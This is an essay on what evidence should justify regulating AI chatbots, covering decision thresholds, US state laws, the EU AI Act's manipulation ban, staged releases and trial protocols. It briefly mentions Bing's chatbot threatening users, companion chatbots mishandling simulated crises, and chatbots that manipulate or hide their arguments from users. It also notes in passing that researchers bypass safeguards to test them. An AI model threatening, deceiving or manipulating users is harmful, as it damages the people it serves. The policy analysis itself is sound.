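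But a government that insists on trial evidence will never get it for some harms, including catastrophes. Casper and colleagues argue that the available evidence is also skewed, because researchers tend to study harms that are easy to measure and companies disclose selectively. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. A good record can also precede a disaster. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. By the formula behind the rule of three, nine successes rule out only failure rates above 28 percent.

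Casper and colleagues want governments to treat substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, differently from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. Process rules produce information, so uncertainty is a reason to adopt them, even when it can be a reason to postpone substantive rules. Their 15 proposals include registering advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

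This answers much of the case for waiting, since a duty to report incidents doesn't take chatbots away from anyone. Casper and colleagues accept that such duties impose burdens but think substantive rules impose far heavier ones. That is probably right for large developers, though a small app maker might find an independent assessment expensive. A bigger problem is that none of the 15 proposals includes a randomized comparison, so a government could adopt them all, receive thousands of incident reports, and still not know whether chatbots had caused the incidents.

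Casper and colleagues count a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors among the calls to wait, because it asks for a high standard of evidence before "highly committal policy". They also found its recommendations too vague to act on. Bommasani and a larger group have since made more concrete recommendations. They want governments to encourage testing before release, require companies to publish their safety practices and test results, monitor harms after release, and protect outside researchers who test products in good faith. They also recommend agreeing in advance on which policy should follow from which evidence, so that people who disagree about when the evidence will arrive can still agree on the response.

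The two groups therefore agree on most of what governments could do now. They still disagree about how much evidence a restriction should require, which depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

### The cost of each mistake

Suppose a government thinks there is a probability p that a chatbot feature does serious harm. Restricting a harmless feature costs F, the cost of a false alarm. Leaving a harmful one alone costs H, the cost of missed harm. Restricting it has the lower expected cost when pH is greater than (1 − p)F, or

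p > F ÷ (F + H)

If missing the harm would do 20 units of damage and a needless warning would do 1, the government should require the warning whenever p, the probability that the feature causes the harm, exceeds 1/21, or about 5 percent. If a needless ban would do 60 units of damage, the government should ban the feature only when p exceeds 60/80, or 75 percent. Evidence that puts p between these two thresholds would justify a warning but not a ban.

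This calculation assumes that the remedy works. If the warning prevented only a twentieth of the harm, omitting it would mean a loss of 1 unit instead of 20, and the threshold would rise from 5 to 50 percent. So evidence that a remedy works can matter as much as evidence of harm, and it is often easier to get because researchers can ethically randomize a safeguard they expect to help.

The formula is less useful when nobody agrees on p. Casper and colleagues quote Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that estimating the probability of catastrophe from highly advanced AI is not meaningful because there are no past data to calibrate the estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor may be right that any particular figure would be spurious. But a government still has to decide whether to act, and the threshold at least shows how confident it would have to be that the harm isn't real before deciding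 not to.

### American chatbot laws

In the first seven months of 2026, 16 American states enacted chatbot laws, from about 100 bills. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by the Virginia legislature's Joint Commission on Technology and Science, finds little evidence of causal effects that would hold across the population. It still recommends legislation, because some users have suffered extreme harm and voluntary commitments by social media companies largely failed. It also cites advice to the British government that documented harm to individuals has been enough to justify regulating other unsafe products.

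Many of the new laws follow California's SB 243, which passed in 2025. They commonly require reminders that the chatbot is not human, a protocol for users who mention suicide, reports to the state and stricter protection for minors. Some of these provisions need much more evidence than others.

Rules requiring crisis protocols need the least evidence from trials. JCOTS describes a study that simulated adolescents in crisis in conversations with 25 chatbots. General-purpose chatbots responded appropriately to mental health emergencies more than 80 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent for companion chatbots. Researchers only had to read the replies to discover this fault, and a legislature can require companies to fix it without knowing the average effect of chatbots on loneliness. Comparisons of different crisis filters could help answer the separate question of whether referring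 users to a hotline prevents suicides.

Reminders that a chatbot is not human have weaker support. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, labelling replies as AI did not make people detectably less sure of themselves, and the experiments did not measure attachment. Since reminders impose little burden, a legislature could reasonably require them and then study their effects.

SB 243 also requires a break reminder every three hours for known minors, and JCOTS recommends one every two hours for all users. In the 981-person ChatGPT trial, the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes a day, so no participant would have seen either reminder on an average day. The evidence for these rules has to come from much heavier users. A company could, at very little cost, randomize the reminder interval among those users and measure their sleep, total use and distress.

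Age limits need the most evidence, because their effect depends on what young people do instead. One of the Virginia bills, HB 635, would have banned companion chatbots for minors if the chatbots were capable of encouraging self-harm, among other things. In a British survey of 13- to 17-year-olds, 79 percent had used an AI companion, and ChatGPT was the favorite. A ban on specialized companion apps might therefore move some teenagers to general-purpose chatbots. Those teenagers would still be confiding in a chatbot, although the simulations suggest they might get better responses in a crisis.

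An age limit on AI companions would also take away a place where some teenagers practise social skills. In an American survey, nearly 40 percent of teenagers who used AI companions said they had applied social skills they practised there to their human relationships. These are self-reports, so they can't show that the companions caused any improvement. A legislature that sets an age limit now is judging whether it would be worse to restrict companions that do no net harm or to allow ones that do, and it should say so instead of claiming that trials have shown a net harm to minors.

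JCOTS wants Virginia to review, after a year, the reports that companies file under any new law. Those reports could show whether companies comply, but not whether the law reduces harm, because they include no comparison group. The legislature could create one by requiring companies to introduce a new reminder to a randomly chosen half of users first. Comparing states with and without a law would provide weaker evidence, since states that pass chatbot laws may differ in other ways. The SAFE BOTs Act, a bill in Congress, would make even that comparison harder. It would order a four-year study of chatbots and minors' mental health but block states from legislating on the same matters.

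### The European Union's counterfactual test

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act, which took effect in February 2025, bans certain manipulative AI systems. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* sets out the conditions, all of which must be met. The system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. These must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they make a decision they would not otherwise have made. The result must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

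Tappin points out that neither the Act nor the European Commission's guidelines define "otherwise". By mid-2026 Tappin knew of no major enforcement case that might have settled the question. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover.

Here is an invented example, in which 30 percent of people who talk to a manipulative chatbot buy a worthless and expensive health supplement.

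| What people would otherwise have had | Share who would buy | Effect of the manipulative chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 10% | +20 points |
| The same chatbot without the manipulation | 22% | +8 points |
| An ordinary sales website | 33% | −3 points |

The second row probably fits the law best, because the Act bans techniques, not chatbots. Akbulut and colleagues made the same comparison when they tested Gemini with and without instructions to manipulate. DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) gives some support for this reading of the Act. The guidelines distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which may appeal to both reason and emotion as long as it explains the system's objectives and how it works. An honest version of the same chatbot would therefore be a natural baseline. But the European Commission's *Commission publishes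 the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) describes the guidelines as non-binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could choose a different baseline.

Even with an agreed baseline, a trial cannot identify which buyers the manipulation affected. If 30 of every 100 people buy the supplement with manipulation and 22 of every 100 buy it without, the manipulation must have caused at least 8 of the 30 purchases. It could have caused all 30 if it also put off the 22 people who would otherwise have bought the supplement. A regulator can use the average effect because the ban covers distorting the behaviour of a group. A customer suing for compensation could use the trial to show only that the probability that manipulation caused their purchase was between 27 and 100 percent.

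The guidelines make it easier for a regulator to use trials from elsewhere. According to the law firm DLA Piper, the deception need not be intentional. Freshfields, another law firm, says a distorting effect need only be "likely" or "capable" of occurring. A sound trial that finds the effect in one population shows that the technique can cause it, which is much easier to establish than the average effect across Europe. A company's null result is weaker evidence in its defence, because the technique might still work on other people.

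A trial can satisfy one condition without settling the others. Velez and colleagues' chatbot hid its arguments about universal basic income from users, which looks deceptive. But it changed their opinions only slightly, which is hard to call significant harm.

In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act to ban AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, but did not reword the ban on manipulation. The new bans apply from 2 December 2026 (Radel-Cormann, *The 2026 revision of the AI Act*, 2026). Enforcing them does not require estimating what users would have decided without the system. Where a company did not intend its system to produce such material, the ban depends on whether the system foreseeably and reproducibly does so without adequate safeguards. Testers can largely determine this by trying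 to make the system produce the material, without a trial on people.

The amendments also widened the Act's rules on testing in real-world conditions. Article 60 already let developers test some high-risk systems this way outside regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised test environments. It now also covers high-risk systems in products covered by existing EU safety rules. For some sectors with their own legislation, a new Article 60a lets member states allow testing once they have adopted a framework for it and notified the Commission.

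These rules permit real-world tests but do not require developers to run randomized trials, and they do not apply to companion chatbots outside the high-risk categories. The main requirements for high-risk systems have been delayed until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. For at least the next year, European law will probably lead to little trial evidence about ordinary chatbots, so such evidence will depend mostly on companies or researchers choosing to produce it.

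### Releasing a model in stages

A company deciding whether to release a model can often get more evidence by first releasing it to a few people. In METR's essay on the Active Site biology trial, one of its researchers argues that trials may be "first among equals" but cannot be the sole basis for judging risk. The trial covered only novices, and studying whether AI helps teams of experts design new weapons would be much harder. Trials may also miss what a model can do once people have built tools around it.

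The essay's proposal for twice-yearly trials therefore depends on whether a company can reverse a release. If a trial revealed a danger, the company would tighten the safeguards on a model it hosts. A few months of extra risk might be tolerable if misuse was unlikely, but not if the potential harm was too severe or the next trial too far away.

The threshold for delaying a release depends heavily on whether the release can be reversed. Suppose delaying a harmless model for more testing causes a loss of 4 units, and releasing a harmful one causes a loss of 2 units every six months. If the company can withdraw the model after six months, delay is worthwhile only when the probability that the model is harmful exceeds 4/6, or 67 percent. If people can download the model and keep using it for ten years, the loss from a harmful model is 40 units and the threshold falls to 4/44, or 9 percent.

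Withdrawal works only if a company has something safer to replace the model with. The METR essay therefore recommends building safeguards before a trial shows they are needed. Filters against misuse for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons probably took teams of engineers months to develop. A company that started only after an alarming result would have to choose between a long delay and an untested filter. Using filters early also lets developers reduce the number of legitimate scientific questions the model refuses.

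Medicine has a similar sequence. Drug developers usually start with a small safety study, then test the drug on some patients, then run a large randomized trial. A regulator reviews the results before the drug goes on sale, and monitoring continues afterwards. A companion app with 4 million users could introduce a new version in stages like these. The last column assumes that the version causes one extra crisis a month per 10,000 users.

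| Stage | Users with the new version | Main question | Extra crises per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests without users | 0 | Does it respond well to simulated crises? | 0 |
| Small trial | 10,000 | Does loneliness rise by less than 0.05 standard deviations? | 1 |
| Large trial | 200,000 | Do crises become more common? | 20 |
| General release with a holdout | 3.8 million | Does harm build up over a year? | 380 |

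Each trial would have a randomly chosen control group as large as the group with the new version. The 200,000 controls in the large trial would then become the holdout group. If the company noticed the problem during the large trial, it would spare hundreds of people a crisis every month. It would also be much more likely to notice the problem with a comparison group than if it released the version to all 4 million users at once, when it would have to distinguish 400 extra crises from the effects of whatever else was changing that month.

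The comparison with medicine has limits. A company may update its app between stages, and a large enough change would send the new version back to an earlier stage. An outside regulator decides whether a drug may go on sale, whereas a chatbot's maker usually decides for itself. Withdrawing a chatbot can also cause harm. JCOTS reports that people attached to a chatbot can suffer grief and anxiety when an update changes its personality. A company planning to reverse a release should also measure the effects of the reversal.

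### Who controls the evidence

Companies have the users, the records and the power to randomize, so they largely decide which trials happen and which results the public sees. Paskov and colleagues discussed 16 studies with practitioners. Nine were published and four were under review. The researchers did not expect to publish the other three, for commercial or security reasons.

Selective publication can make a harmful product look almost harmless. Suppose a chatbot raises loneliness by 0.05 standard deviations, and its maker runs many trials, each with a standard error of 0.05. If the maker publishes only the half with the lowest estimates, the published estimates will average about 0.01. Even if every published trial were sound, a review of them would understate the harm by about four-fifths. Academic journals may create the opposite bias if they prefer striking findings of harm to null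 results.

Companies also have legal reasons not to look for faults in their systems. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning that an engineer's email about a possible fault could later help somebody sue the company. Without a duty to keep records, a company may be better off not knowing about such faults. Social media followed this pattern. JCOTS recounts that much of the hard information about platforms' safety came out through whistleblowers, journalists and lawsuits, including one in New Mexico that ended in a $375 million verdict against Meta for misleading the public.

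Outside researchers can test public chatbots without permission, but many companies' terms of service forbid methods they need, such as trying to bypass a safeguard to test it. A legal safe harbour of the kind Bommasani and colleagues recommend would protect them from lawsuits. It would not let them assign users to different versions of a product or obtain usage records, so some trials will still need the company's cooperation or a law that compels it.

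### What a protocol should fix in advance

Researchers and companies can prevent many later arguments by publishing a protocol before anyone sees the results. Here is one for the small trial of the imaginary companion app.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Version | The exact model, instructions and safety filter, frozen for four weeks |
| Population | Adult users in Canada, excluding people in crisis |
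| Comparison | The app's current version |
| Harm and margin | Loneliness after four weeks, rising by no more than 0.05 standard deviations |
| Stopping rule | An outside committee reviews serious incidents weekly and can halt the trial |
| Independent access | A university team receives the assignments, outcomes and dropout records |
| Publication | The team publishes within six months, whatever the result |
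| Decision | Proceed if the whole confidence interval is below 0.05, withdraw if it is all above, otherwise extend the trial |

If the new version had no effect on loneliness and all 20,000 people answered the final survey, it would have about a 94 percent chance of passing. A trial with 500 people in each group would have a margin of error of about 0.12 and would nearly always end in an extension. The decision rule therefore gives the company a reason to run a large enough trial, since an imprecise result no longer counts as a pass.

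The stopping rule matters because repeated checks produce false alarms. If analysts tested a harmless product for a difference at five evenly spaced points, using the usual 5 percent threshold each time, they would wrongly find one in about 14 percent of trials. They can correct for this by requiring stronger evidence at each check. A company may accept some false alarms about harm if pausing a trial causes little disruption, but it should never end a trial early just because the results look reassuring, since harm that grows with use might not have appeared yet.

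Protocols should also specify whether the decision concerns users' current skill with AI or what they could do after years of practice. The METR essay recommends recording experts' predictions before the trial, which shows whether a result should change anyone's estimate of the risk.

Publishing everything would be unwise when a trial concerns weapons, because a detailed account of what helped novices could help an attacker. Casper and colleagues suggest giving authorities the full documents and the public a redacted version. The public version of a trial report could still include the protocol, the number of participants, and the estimate with its confidence interval, while leaving out the tasks and the model's answers. An independent team should decide what to remove, because the company has an interest in withholding embarrassing results by calling them dangerous.
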